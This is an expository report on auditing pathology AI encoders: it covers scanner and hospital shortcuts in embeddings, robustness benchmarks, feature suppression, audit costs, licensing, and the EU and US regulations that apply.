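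Changing one property of a tile usually changes others. If the nuclei grow by 20 per cent in diameter and their centres stay in place, their area grows by 44 per cent. The tile becomes more crowded and contains more blue-purple stain, so a model that responds only to the overall amount of stain would seem to respond to nuclear size. *CPathOGen* reports tests confirming that the requested property changed, but acknowledges that properties outside the controls may change too. Measuring colour, crowding and cell counts in both images of a pair would expose at least the most obvious side effects.

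Side effects are harder to avoid in methods that start from a desired prediction. The program used by Qin and colleagues takes an image of colon tissue that a model classifies as normal and a target such as "tumour", then generates a version of the image that moves the prediction towards the target. This can reveal a cue that nobody thought to test. But the program can change several properties at once, and the auditor then has to work out which one moved the prediction.

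Image edits are also hard to scale to a whole slide. Qin and colleagues note that earlier generators mostly edit small tiles and don't carry a change coherently across a larger area of tissue. In *CPathOGen*'s survival test, the program replaced only one of each patient's 16 tiles, so the predictions barely changed. On a slide with 10,000 patches, editing a single patch would normally have even less effect. Removing a feature is much easier at this scale, because the auditor can subtract it from every patch.

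The generator's biases can also hide a shortcut. Emb2Img was trained on the same collection of tumours as PICASSO's dictionary, and *CPathOGen* was trained only on breast cancer. If most training slides with dense lymphocytes came from one hospital, a generator could learn to draw lymphocytes in that hospital's shade of pink. A model that relies on the shade would then respond to the "lymphocyte" edit, and pathologists would see nothing wrong with the image. *CPathOGen* also places cells by their centres and has no control for gland architecture, so users cannot request a cribriform gland. Pathologists have not yet formally assessed its images.

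The auditor can also check these results on real tissue. Taking patches from a single slide keeps the stain and scanner the same, and a separate program can count the lymphocytes in each patch. The auditor can then see whether the prediction rises with the count. Other properties will vary between these patches too, so the comparison doesn't replace a controlled edit. But if the prediction responds strongly to generated lymphocytes and not at all to real ones, the auditor has reason to suspect the generator first.

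## Finding traces of scanners, hospitals and slide preparation

Two laboratories can stain neighbouring slices of one tumour and produce slides that differ visibly in colour. Pathologists learn to ignore the difference, but an encoder does so only if its training happens to teach it to. Embeddings therefore often carry traces of how a laboratory prepared and scanned a slide, and a task model can rely on these traces instead of signs of disease.

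Nearly every step of preparing and scanning a slide leaves traces in the image. Fixatives affect the texture of tissue, thicker slices take up more stain, staining times vary, and each scanner has its own optics and colour processing. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also lists surgical technique among the differences between medical centres.

### When a trace becomes a shortcut

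Suppose that moving a slide from scanner A to scanner B shifts a patch's embedding by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. If a task model computes a weighted sum with weights $\mathbf{c}$, its score changes by $\mathbf{c}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta}$. If the shift is consistent, a probe can tell the scanners apart even when this product is zero and the prediction stays the same. In the invented example from earlier sections, dark stain had the direction (0, 0, 1). If scanner B adds 0.4 in that direction, the score of the mucin detector, with weights (0.6, −0.8, 0), does not change. The score of the inflammation model, with weights (0.5, 1, 0.8), rises by 0.32, which would raise a prediction of 74 per cent to 80 per cent.

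This overlap can arise by chance. It becomes a shortcut when scanner and diagnosis are correlated in the training data. If scanner B scanned most of the cancer slides, training moves the weights toward $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ because doing so reduces the training error. An auditor therefore needs one test for whether a trace is present and another for whether the predictions depend on it.

### Probing embeddings for their origin

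To test for these traces, the auditor records each slide's hospital, scanner or staining batch and trains a probe to predict it from the embeddings. The test slides should come from patients who are not in the probe's training data, because the probe could otherwise succeed by matching slides of the same tumour. Each hospital should also contribute the same mix of diagnoses, or the probe could use the diagnosis to predict the hospital.

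Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, probed 20 pathology encoders on 20,400 patches from Camelyon, a lymph node collection. For each patch, their probe finds the most similar patches from other slides and predicts their most common label. Its balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) was 0.91 to 1.00 for the medical centre and 0.93 to 0.99 for tumour versus normal tissue. DINOv2-B, an encoder trained on everyday photographs, also reached 0.91 for the centre, so the trace must be plain in the images.

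A label such as "centre" combines stain, scanner, fixation and patient population, so a successful probe doesn't show which of them left the trace. This matters even more for the audit in *Towards Trustworthy Biological Alignment in TabPFN-Probed Pathology Foundation Models* (Bhattacharjee, Das and colleagues, September 2026), which examined five encoders on 240 tissue samples from breast, skin and brain, with gene activity measured at many spots on each. In one group of samples, a linear probe identified the section that a spot came from at up to 214 times the chance rate. If chance is one divided by the number of sections, and there were at most 240 sections, the probe's best accuracy was at least 89 per cent.

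The study calls this a site-specific shortcut, but each section also comes from a particular patient and tumour, so some of what the probe recognised may be real biology. The dataset has no consistent records of scanner, stain or site that could separate site effects from biology.

The main test used TabPFN, a model for tabular data that predicts new cases from labelled examples without further training. TabPFN predicted the activity of gene pathways (sets of genes that work together) from the embeddings. For UNI, the average correlation with the measured activity was 0.303. It fell by 62 per cent, to 0.114, when the labelled examples came from a different organ. UNI kept about half of its signal on breast and skin but lost nearly all of it on brain. The other four encoders had correlations of only about 0.05 before the change of organ, so there was little signal to lose.

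Much of that loss may be legitimate, since the link between a tissue's appearance and its gene activity differs between organs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that changing the organ is a stress test and doesn't show whether an embedding ignores irrelevant differences. Altering the images caused less loss. UNI kept at least 95 per cent of its signal when they flipped or rotated the patches and about 72 per cent under the heaviest blur and colour changes.

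They also shuffled the pathway values among spots within each section, which breaks the link between a spot's appearance and its own gene activity but preserves differences between sections. UNI's correlation fell to 0.120, compared with 0.016 when they shuffled the values without this restriction. According to the study's methods, any correlation that survives the shuffle within sections reflects section membership, so 0.120 of the 0.303 should be suspect. The results section instead describes it as biology that remains after the shortcut is removed. The 0.120 and 0.303 are only roughly comparable because the shuffled test used 256 labelled examples and the main test used 512.

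### Whether the tissue or the hospital dominates

A probe can identify the source hospital from nearly every encoder's embeddings, so the probe alone is a poor way to choose between encoders. Robustness benchmarks instead compare how strongly the embeddings reflect the hospital with how strongly they reflect the tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) introduced the Robustness Index for this purpose. It also found that when cancer types were misclassified, the misleading images tended to be of other cancers from the same centre.

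Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, built the index into PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres. For each patch, a program looks at the nearest neighbours and counts those with the same tissue class from another centre ($SO$) and those with another class from the same centre ($OS$). It ignores neighbours that match on both or neither:

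$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{\sum_i SO_i}{\sum_i (SO_i + OS_i)}$$

An index of 1 means that only tissue determines which patches lie close together, and 0 means that only the centre does. The journal version, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), reports robustness deficits in all 20 encoders it evaluated.

The index has a weakness that Grisi and colleagues document. Many patches have no informative neighbours within the fixed neighbourhood and drop out of the score. On Camelyon, UNI's index rests on fewer than 10 per cent of the patches and Virchow2's on 31 per cent. Their own measure, CRoMa, searches outwards from each patch until it has five neighbours of each informative kind. If $d_{SO}$ and $d_{OS}$ are the average distances to them, then

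$$\mathrm{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}$$

For example, if a patch's average distance is 0.30 to the same tissue from other hospitals and 0.20 to different tissue from the same hospital, the margin is −0.2, and the hospital influences that patch's representation more than the tissue type does.

| Encoder | Accuracy for centre | Accuracy for tumour | Robustness Index | Median CRoMa | Patches with a margin of zero or below |
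|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.988 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 0.954 | 0.971 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37% |
| UNI | 0.999 | 0.982 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Hibou-L | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 35% |

Hibou-L, another pathology encoder, recognises tumour as well as CONCH does, yet almost all of its patches lie closer to different tissue from the same hospital than to the same tissue from another hospital. Even with Virchow2, this happens for one patch in eight. The encoder trained on photographs is more robust than UNI but the worst of the six at recognising tumour, so a robustness score is of little use without an accuracy score.

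Encoders that process whole slides are no less affected by the centre a slide comes from. Grisi and colleagues tested four on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, and PRISM was the only encoder in which tissue outweighed the centre for the typical biopsy. On a larger set labelled by grade group, the centre outweighed tissue in all four.

Developers have started to compete on these benchmarks. In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) present an encoder from Caris Life Sciences with an average PathoROB index of 0.892, ahead of Virchow2 at 0.861 and UNI at 0.598. They trained it on about 575,000 slides, far fewer than Virchow2's 3.1 million, so a larger archive is not the only way to make a model more robust. Caris ran its own model, and the other models' scores came from a public leaderboard. An outside group should repeat the comparison before a hospital relies on the 0.03 lead over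 Virchow2.

### Scanning the same slide again

Comparing hospitals always means comparing different patients, but scanning one set of slides on several machines holds the tissue constant, so the auditor can attribute any change in the embedding or the prediction to the scan. The PLISM dataset contains images of the same tissue under different scanners and stains. Li and colleagues report how often an encoder places the matching patch among the ten nearest candidates. Virchow2 did so for 61 per cent of patches after a change of scanner, 31 per cent after a change of stain and 16 per cent after both. Every encoder in the comparison matched fewer patches after a change of stain than after a change of scanner.

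Restaining is harder to arrange than rescanning because it uses up tissue or time. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) propose simulating restaining by shifting the colours of existing images towards measured reference stains. An auditor can then report how a model's performance changes under a known staining condition.

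The prostate grading system of Zafeiriou and colleagues gave the same biopsies different grades when the scanner changed, which shows why rescanning is worthwhile. The table compares the system's grades with those of three pathologists.

| | Leica | Grundium | Hamamatsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with pathologist 1 (κ) | 0.804 | 0.812 | 0.660 |
| Agreement with pathologist 2 (κ) | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.634 |
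| Agreement with pathologist 3 (κ, under 60 slides) | 0.795 | 0.734 | 0.729 |
| Active features per square of tissue | 46.7 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| Reconstruction error | 26% | 27% | 25% |

The dictionary's own statistics showed no sign of a problem on the Hamamatsu scans, because a dictionary can reconstruct a misleading embedding as well as a sound one. If a scanner causes the encoder to produce an embedding typical of pattern 4 for tissue that is pattern 5, the dictionary's features will describe pattern 4. Something like this may have happened in one biopsy that all three pathologists placed in Grade Group 5. The system also assigned Grade Group 5 on the Leica and Grundium scans, but on the Hamamatsu scan it found no pattern 5 and assigned Grade Group 4.

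Zafeiriou and colleagues also tested a network that takes UNI2-h's output directly, without the dictionary. They compared how well each network detected cancer, pattern 4 and pattern 5 across scanners, with 24 comparisons per scanner. On Hamamatsu scans, the network with the dictionary stayed within 0.03 of its Leica AUROC in 7 comparisons, and the direct network in 4. They conclude that the loss arises before the dictionary, which suggests that the encoder or the scan itself caused it. The only internal warning sign was the drop in the named features' share of the activation. An auditor could track that share on new scanners, but one scanner is too little evidence to set an alarm threshold.

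### Holding out hospitals and reversing the correlation

A held-out hospital contributes no slides for training or for choosing thresholds. If the model performs well at its own hospitals and badly at the new one, a shortcut is one possible reason. A different mix of cases or a different way of grading could have the same effect, so it helps to hold out each hospital in turn and compare results within each diagnosis.

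Grisi and colleagues tested this more directly by controlling how strongly centre and diagnosis were related. They trained simple classifiers on data in which the two were unrelated, then strengthened the relation in steps until it was complete, and measured how much of the classifiers' above-chance performance disappeared. Encoders with a higher CRoMa lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three benchmarks when the test patches came from centres in the training data. The correlations were lower at unseen centres, at 0.64 to 0.85, presumably because other differences between hospitals also affected the results there. A strong trace in the embedding therefore predicts how easily a task model will learn a shortcut, if the training data contain one.

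A tissue fold is a crease that forms when the slice is laid on the glass, and it has nothing to do with cancer. Kim and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on data in which folds occurred with normal tissue, then tested it on data in which this correlation was completely reversed, so that folds occurred with tumour. The classifier had learned to associate folds with normal tissue. Its sensitivity, the share of tumour samples that it classified as tumour, averaged 0.990 on data with the original correlation and 0.612 on the reversed data.

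To repair this, they searched the PICASSO dictionary the same way as for lymphocyte features. Using 1,000 patches with folds and 1,000 without, they found five fold features. When they set these five to zero in the test data, without retraining the classifier, sensitivity rose to 0.950.

### What happened to specificity

Kim and colleagues describe the outcome using only sensitivity. Specificity, the share of normal samples that the classifier labels as normal, is at least as important here, because a classifier that labelled every sample as tumour would have a sensitivity of 1.

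An invented classifier shows how the repair could fail. It gives a patch 2 points for tumour, subtracts 3 for a fold and adds a constant 0.5. It labels a patch "tumour" if the total is above zero, and the constant puts that threshold halfway between the scores of the two kinds of training patch.

| Patch | Where it occurs | Score as trained | Score with fold features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal with fold | Training data | −2.5 (correct) | +0.5 (false alarm) |
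| Tumour without fold | Training data | +2.5 (correct) | +2.5 (correct) |
| Normal without fold | Reversed data | +0.5 (false alarm) | +0.5 (false alarm) |
| Tumour with fold | Reversed data | −0.5 (missed) | +2.5 (correct) |

On the reversed data, removing the fold features raises sensitivity from 0 to 100 per cent but leaves specificity at zero, because the normal patches there have no folds and the removal doesn't change them. On data like the training set, the removal lowers specificity, because the classifier learned its threshold when nearly all normal tissue had folds. Without the fold features, every patch looks more like the tumours it was trained on.

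The real classifier may have behaved much better than this. To check, an auditor would report sensitivity on tumour tissue and specificity on normal tissue, each with and without folds, before and after the removal. The auditor would also rebuild the embeddings without removing any feature, as a control, because the program that suppressed the folds also discarded the residual.

### Suppressing features before training

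Removing the features before training avoids the threshold problem, because the task model then learns from the same kind of embedding that it will later receive. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues tested this in *EXPOSE* (August 2026) on tissue cores from patients who had surgery for prostate cancer. They scanned 8,141 cores on both an Aperio and a 3DHistech scanner and trained a dictionary of 3,840 features on the embeddings of H0-mini, a small pathology encoder. They then trained a linear probe to tell the scanners apart. Differences in disease could not help the probe, because the same cores went through both scanners. They masked the features that the probe weighted most heavily towards the 3DHistech scanner, then trained a classifier on only the Aperio scans to predict relapse within five years.

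The table gives the AUROC for relapse on held-out patients. The standard slices are 2.5 micrometres thick.

| Test set | Original embedding | All 3,840 features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard preparation, Aperio | 0.682 | 0.692 | 0.694 | 0.692 |
| Same cores, 3DHistech | 0.686 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.691 |
| Cores from another part of the prostate | 0.654 | 0.655 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
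| Slices 1 micrometre thick | 0.605 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.586 |
| Slices 10 micrometres thick | 0.582 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.596 |
| Much longer staining | 0.617 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.627 |

The original embedding performed as well on the new scanner as on the old one (0.686 and 0.682), so there was no scanner-related loss to correct. The embeddings contained a scanner trace, but using it would not have helped the relapse classifier during training, because all its training images came from one scanner. The large losses in performance were on the thin, thick and heavily stained slices, which were not in the scanner probe's training data.

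Masking 3,500 features improved the average over the last four test sets from 0.614 to 0.622. The largest gain was on cores from another part of the prostate, which had the standard thickness, stain and scanner, so removing scanner traces is unlikely to explain it. The classifier may have overfitted less because it had only 340 features left. Masking 3,500 features at random would test this, but Witte and colleagues report random masking only for a measure of how the embeddings cluster. Masking 3,500 features was also the best of 13 settings on these same test sets, which makes the gain look larger. On thin slices, the dictionary lowered performance, and masking never restored it to the original level.

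### When suppression repairs a model and when it hides the fault

Suppression works best when a feature responds only to the artefact, the task model has learned to use that feature, and the tissue is still readable despite the artefact. Folds often fail the last condition because they stack two layers of tissue, and removing the fold features from the embedding does not reveal the cells underneath. A pathologist would look at another slice, but a model with its fold features suppressed would still give a confident answer. Hospitals should therefore keep the fold features as a quality check, even if they hide them from the task model.

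Suppression can also delete disease. Suppose an auditor removes everything along a scanner direction $\mathbf{p}$, and a disease pattern has the direction $\mathbf{u}$, both of length 1. The squared length of the disease direction that survives is

$$1 - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{u})^2$$

If $\mathbf{p}$ and the disease direction have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing $\mathbf{p}$ also removes 36 per cent of the disease signal. The overlap will be especially large if the auditor found $\mathbf{p}$ by comparing hospitals with different patients. A referral centre receives more aggressive cancers, so the features that best identify it may include those for high-grade tumour. Finding the direction from paired scans, as Witte and colleagues did, avoids this error. The auditor can also test the model with $\mathbf{p}$ removed on slides from a single scanner in a single hospital. A loss of accuracy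 there would mean that the removal took out useful signal.

The trace sometimes survives suppression because other features, or the part of the embedding outside the dictionary, may contain the same information. A task model trained on what is left can then learn the shortcut again. A simple check is to train a new probe on the embeddings after suppression. If it still identifies the scanner, the trace remains even though the features that made it visible are gone. Correcting both the images and the embeddings may not remove it either. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a finding by Kömen and colleagues that performance still dropped across medical centres after they combined stain normalisation with a statistical correction of the embeddings.

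Changing the training data is often a better fix. If diagnosis and scanner are correlated in the training slides, a hospital can rescan some of the slides or rebalance the set so that the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours under controlled staining and scanning, found encouraging robustness in several foundation models, particularly after the researchers added a small number of slides with varied stains to the training data.

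Developers can also retrain the encoder. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that this raised the average Robustness Index of every encoder it tested, by 0.048 to 0.366. How well neighbouring patches matched in tissue class changed comparatively little. The indices tended towards about 0.9 after retraining, so the centre still had some influence on the embeddings. Retraining also changes the embeddings, so existing dictionaries and task models would need replacing and the audit would have to start again.

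For the Gleason system, Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest training the dictionary on scans from more machines. That may help the dictionary describe Hamamatsu scans, but according to their evidence, the loss occurs before the dictionary is applied. Retraining the encoder, or training the grading network on scans from all three machines, seems more likely to correct the grades.

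## What stands in the way of routine audits in hospitals

A hospital that buys a grading model usually can't run most of these tests, because they require access to the model's embeddings or weights. Even with access, an audit takes pathologists' time, and a new scanner or software version can make the findings out of date.

### Getting access to a commercial model

Paige Prostate and Ibex Galen both have regulatory approval for detecting cancer on slides, and Innani and colleagues cite them as signs that clinical adoption is possible. A hospital can submit rescanned or edited slides to such a product and compare the outputs. To name or remove features, the hospital would also need the embeddings, and the vendor may have no arrangement for supplying them.

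Embeddings take up little space, so file size is not a good reason to refuse to keep them. At four bytes per number, the UNI embeddings of a slide with 10,000 patches take up about 41 megabytes. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) gives the size of a typical slide scanned at 20× as 1 to 2 gigabytes, so keeping the embeddings would add only 2 to 4 per cent to the storage each slide needs.

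A better reason to withhold embeddings is that a competitor with enough patches and their embeddings could train its own network to imitate the encoder. The vendor can limit this risk by exporting embeddings only for an agreed set of audit slides, or by running the auditor's software on its own computers and returning the results. If the vendor runs the software, the auditor should label the named and random feature sets with code numbers so that the vendor's staff can't tell which results would look good.

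Hospitals have the most leverage before they sign a contract with a vendor. The contract could require the vendor to provide embeddings for the audit slides and the weights of the task model, give notice before every software update, and allow the hospital to publish the findings. It should also define "validated". Innani and colleagues cite a consensus of the Pathology Innovation Collaborative Community that "validation" has substantially different meanings in machine learning, laboratory practice, regulation and business. A vendor may call a model validated because it did well on held-out data, while the laboratory expects evidence from slides like its own.

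Patient privacy restricts how a hospital can share slides with outside readers. Wang and Odabachian note that scans can contain health information in their metadata and sometimes in the photographed slide label. The hospital can remove both, or let the readers log in to its own system so that no images leave it.

### What research licences allow

Researchers can download UNI and UNI2-h under the CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 licence. It lets people share the original models for non-commercial purposes if they give credit, but not distribute modified versions. UNI has further terms that cover models others train on its outputs, including sparse autoencoders.

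Two groups have handled this licence differently. mnhcorp published the Histoscope dictionary under UNI's licence, for non-commercial academic research only, and prohibits its use for clinical decisions. Zafeiriou and colleagues did not share their trained Gleason models because the UNI2-h licence restricts the distribution of derivatives, but they offer the code on reasonable request.

Checking a feature's name requires the original dictionary as well as the code. Someone who retrained the Gleason dictionary from a different seed would get different features, so they could test whether a cribriform map still works but not whether a particular feature was labeled correctly. Histoscope's users can examine the original dictionary and use a published checksum to confirm they have the same file. Few people seem to be doing so, since the download page showed two downloads in the previous month.

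It is also unclear whether a hospital audit counts as non-commercial academic research, particularly if the hospital uses the result to decide whether to keep paying for a product. Written permission from the encoder's owner would settle the question for one hospital. A better solution would be a standard exception in these licences that lets auditors share dictionaries, probes and feature names to check a model.

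### How many hours an audit takes

The estimate below is for one model and one dictionary. Three pathologists judge 96 features and 48 control panels, as in the reader study outlined earlier. The times per item are assumptions that a laboratory could replace with measured times after a short pilot.

| Task | Assumptions | Pathologist hours |
|---|---|---|
| Name the features | 144 panels, 3 minutes each, 3 readers | 21.6 |
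| Repeat some panels weeks later | 24 panels, 3 minutes each, 3 readers | 3.6 |
| Discuss disagreements | 1.5 hours, 3 readers | 4.5 |
| Check the finished names on new patches | 30 names, 20 patches each, 10 seconds per patch, 1 new reader | 1.7 |
| Review predictions after removing features | 120 regions, 1 minute each, 3 readers | 6.0 |
| Review slides whose result changed with the scanner | 40 slides, 5 minutes each, 2 readers | 6.7 |
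| Plan the audit, decide and write it up | 1 lead pathologist | 10.0 |
| Total | | 54.1 |

This comes to almost seven eight-hour days, not counting the work of data scientists and scanning staff. If each panel takes five minutes instead of three, the total rises to about 71 hours.

Naming a sample of features takes a modest amount of time, but naming a whole dictionary takes too long to be practical. Three readers would need a combined 1,500 hours to name only the 10,000 or so more common features in PICASSO's dictionary, which is nearly a full working year for one pathologist. An auditor who only wants to know what drives a particular prediction can rank the features by their effect on it and show readers the top 40 with 20 controls. This takes nine hours instead of 21.6, but the auditor learns little about the rest of the dictionary.

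Hospitals that use the same encoder and dictionary could also share the work, if the licence lets them exchange the dictionary. In the table, naming the features, repeating panels and discussing disagreements take 29.7 hours, and one group could do this for everyone. Each hospital would still spend 24.4 hours checking the names on its own slides and testing its own predictions. Together, ten hospitals would need about 274 hours instead of 541.

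Many departments would struggle to find even 24 hours. In a 2018 survey by the Royal College of Pathologists, only 3 per cent of the UK's histopathology departments said they had enough staff to meet clinical demand. The figure is eight years old, but it shows that the shortage predates any work on auditing AI. If auditing has no protected time, it takes time away from diagnosing patients.

### When an audit goes out of date

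A feature's name applies only to one dictionary and one version of the encoder. Replacing UNI with UNI2-h changes the length of the embedding, so the old dictionary can't process it and the failure is obvious. Retraining an encoder without changing the length of its output is more dangerous, because the old dictionary still runs even though a feature named "mucin" may now respond to something else.

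Wang and Odabachian advise laboratories to monitor a model's performance after changes to scanners, staining protocols, software or patient populations. An audit of internal features has to cover more kinds of change, because some affect the names given to the features and others affect only the model's predictions.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder weights | All feature names and every test that used them | The whole audit, with a new dictionary |
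| New task model on the same encoder | Findings about what the prediction depends on | Removal tests and shortcut tests |
| New dictionary for the same encoder | All feature names | Naming and removal tests |
| New scanner, or new scanner software | Activations and predictions | Rescan reference slides, compare both, and check some names |
| New stain, fixative or slice thickness | Activations and predictions | Prepare neighbouring slices both ways and compare them |
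| New type of patient or specimen | Names tested on other tissue, and the list of shortcuts tested | Check names and predictions on the new cases |
| Several similar errors or overrides | The original claim about the model | An audit of those cases |

A hospital may not hear about a change to a vendor's software. To detect one, it can keep a fixed set of digital slides and run them through the product every month. The images are identical each time, so any difference in the output larger than rounding error means the software has changed.

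To check a scanner change, the laboratory needs to rescan glass slides. If it rescans 60 after a repair and no diagnosis changes, the true rate of changed diagnoses could still be about 5 per cent, because at that rate all 60 would be unchanged about one time in 20. Stains also fade, so the laboratory has to renew the set of slides from time to time. Repeating the audit on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, is a way to check for gradual drift that no single event would reveal.

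### What European law requires

The European rules most relevant to an audit are in the EU's AI Act, but they don't yet apply to pathology products. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under certain other EU laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the medical device and in vitro diagnostic regulations among these laws. Software that diagnoses or grades cancer from tissue generally falls under the diagnostic regulation, in a class that needs this assessment.

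The amendment delayed the high-risk rules for these products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One stated reason is that technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had by then published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

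#### Transparency and oversight

From August 2028, Article 13 of the Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice) and override its output. Hospitals, as users, will have to assign competent staff to oversee the system and monitor how it performs.

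These articles don't require anyone to name an encoder's features or test whether a prediction depends on them. A vendor could probably comply by providing performance figures, clear instructions and an override button. An audit could still supply useful evidence for the list of limitations, for example by showing that grades change on one make of scanner.

#### Who may inspect the weights

The Act comes closest to an inspection of internals in point 4.5 of its seventh annex, which the amended Act applies to diagnostic products. The European Commission's *Annex 7* lets notified bodies, the organisations that member states designate to assess products before sale, inspect a vendor's trained model and its parameters. But a notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means of checking conformity, find them insufficient, and submit a reasoned request. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces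 the annex's next sentence, which makes this access subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

The notified body may inspect the model's weights but has no duty to, and it would not do so if the vendor's test results satisfied it. *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) explains that public authorities enforcing the Act have their own rights to information, under a duty of confidentiality. Hospitals and independent pathologists have neither of these powers.

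The Act may also help hospitals indirectly, because it requires a company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model to agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access it needs to comply. A vendor with this access to its supplier's encoder is better placed to offer its customers an audit. Suppliers of openly licensed tools and components are exempt, unless they supply general-purpose AI models.

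#### Exceptions and pending changes

Older products may be exempt from these rules for years. Under the European Union amendment, a vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without additional certification, as long as the design stays unchanged. A hospital could buy a grading tool in 2030 that has never had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption, so vendors have a reason to keep an old encoder even when a more robust one is available.

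The Commission may also narrow the Act's requirements before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt measures specifying where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that certain duties, including those on transparency and human oversight, can be limited.

A separate reform of the device and diagnostic regulations, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, could go further. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that it would end fixed five-year recertification. This would remove one regular occasion for re-examining a product, so the date a hospital sets for repeating its own audit would matter more. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release from Germany's association of technical inspection bodies, warns that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association's members work in testing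 and certification, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome.

The July amendment made such a move for machinery. It put machinery on a separate list of products to which most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and required the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules. If diagnostic products were moved to the same list, Articles 13 and 14 and the annex on access to trained models would no longer apply to them directly, and any replacement would depend on the diagnostic regulation. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the reform in December.

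Until then, the diagnostic regulation remains the main law for these products. It requires manufacturers to show that a test measures something clinically relevant, performs well in the laboratory and gives useful results in patients, and to monitor it after sale. It doesn't require them to explain the model's internal features. Under certain conditions, hospitals may build and use their own tests without review by a notified body. A hospital that does so has all the access an audit needs. However, it can't base a clinical test on UNI2-h without separate permission, because the licence covers only academic research.

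### What US rules require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews commercial pathology software as a medical device, focusing on its intended use and on evidence of safety and performance. The agency's published transparency principles for machine learning devices are only recommendations, and they cover what users need to know about a device, not the meaning of its internal numbers.

A manufacturer that plans to update its product can submit a predetermined change control plan with its FDA application. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan should describe each change, set out a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its risks. Innani and colleagues list these plans among the frameworks that a hospital can check a vendor's disclosures against.

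Such a plan would be a natural place to specify what triggers a repeat audit. If it allows the vendor to retrain the encoder, the protocol could require a new dictionary and new removal tests before release. The vendor is not obliged to include these requirements, so hospitals would have to ask for them.

Laboratories that develop tests for their own use face different rules. In May 2024, the FDA issued a regulation that would have gradually brought these laboratory-developed tests under its medical device requirements. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, and the agency withdrew the change that September. Laboratories must still comply with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which set standards for staff qualifications, test validation, quality control and quality assurance, as Wang and Odabachian describe. CLIA inspectors can ask whether a laboratory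 has shown that its test works, but the rules don't require the laboratory to find out why it works.

### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Hospitals would have a stronger reason to pay for audits if explanations were known to prevent mistakes. Research so far has mostly tested whether a clinician does better when a model shows an explanation for one case, which is a narrower question.

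In *The explainability paradox*, Evans and colleagues (2022) surveyed and interviewed pathologists to learn how they interpret several kinds of explanation in digital pathology. They also described conflicts that developers face. An explanation that pathologists find easy and familiar can also give them unwarranted confidence in the model. The study examined how pathologists understood and valued the explanations, but did not measure how many wrong predictions they caught.

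Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) measured this outside pathology, in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model, and others with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps meant to show what the model had based its predictions on.

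| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2), so they may have helped slightly or not at all. Even at the upper limit, clinicians would have been less accurate than they were without AI.

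In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians AI advice on chest X-rays. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the relevant region marked on the image were correct about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for those who saw a comparison with similar past cases. When the advice was wrong, the figures were about 24 and 26 per cent. Marking the region made physicians more likely to accept good advice, but it didn't help them reject bad advice.

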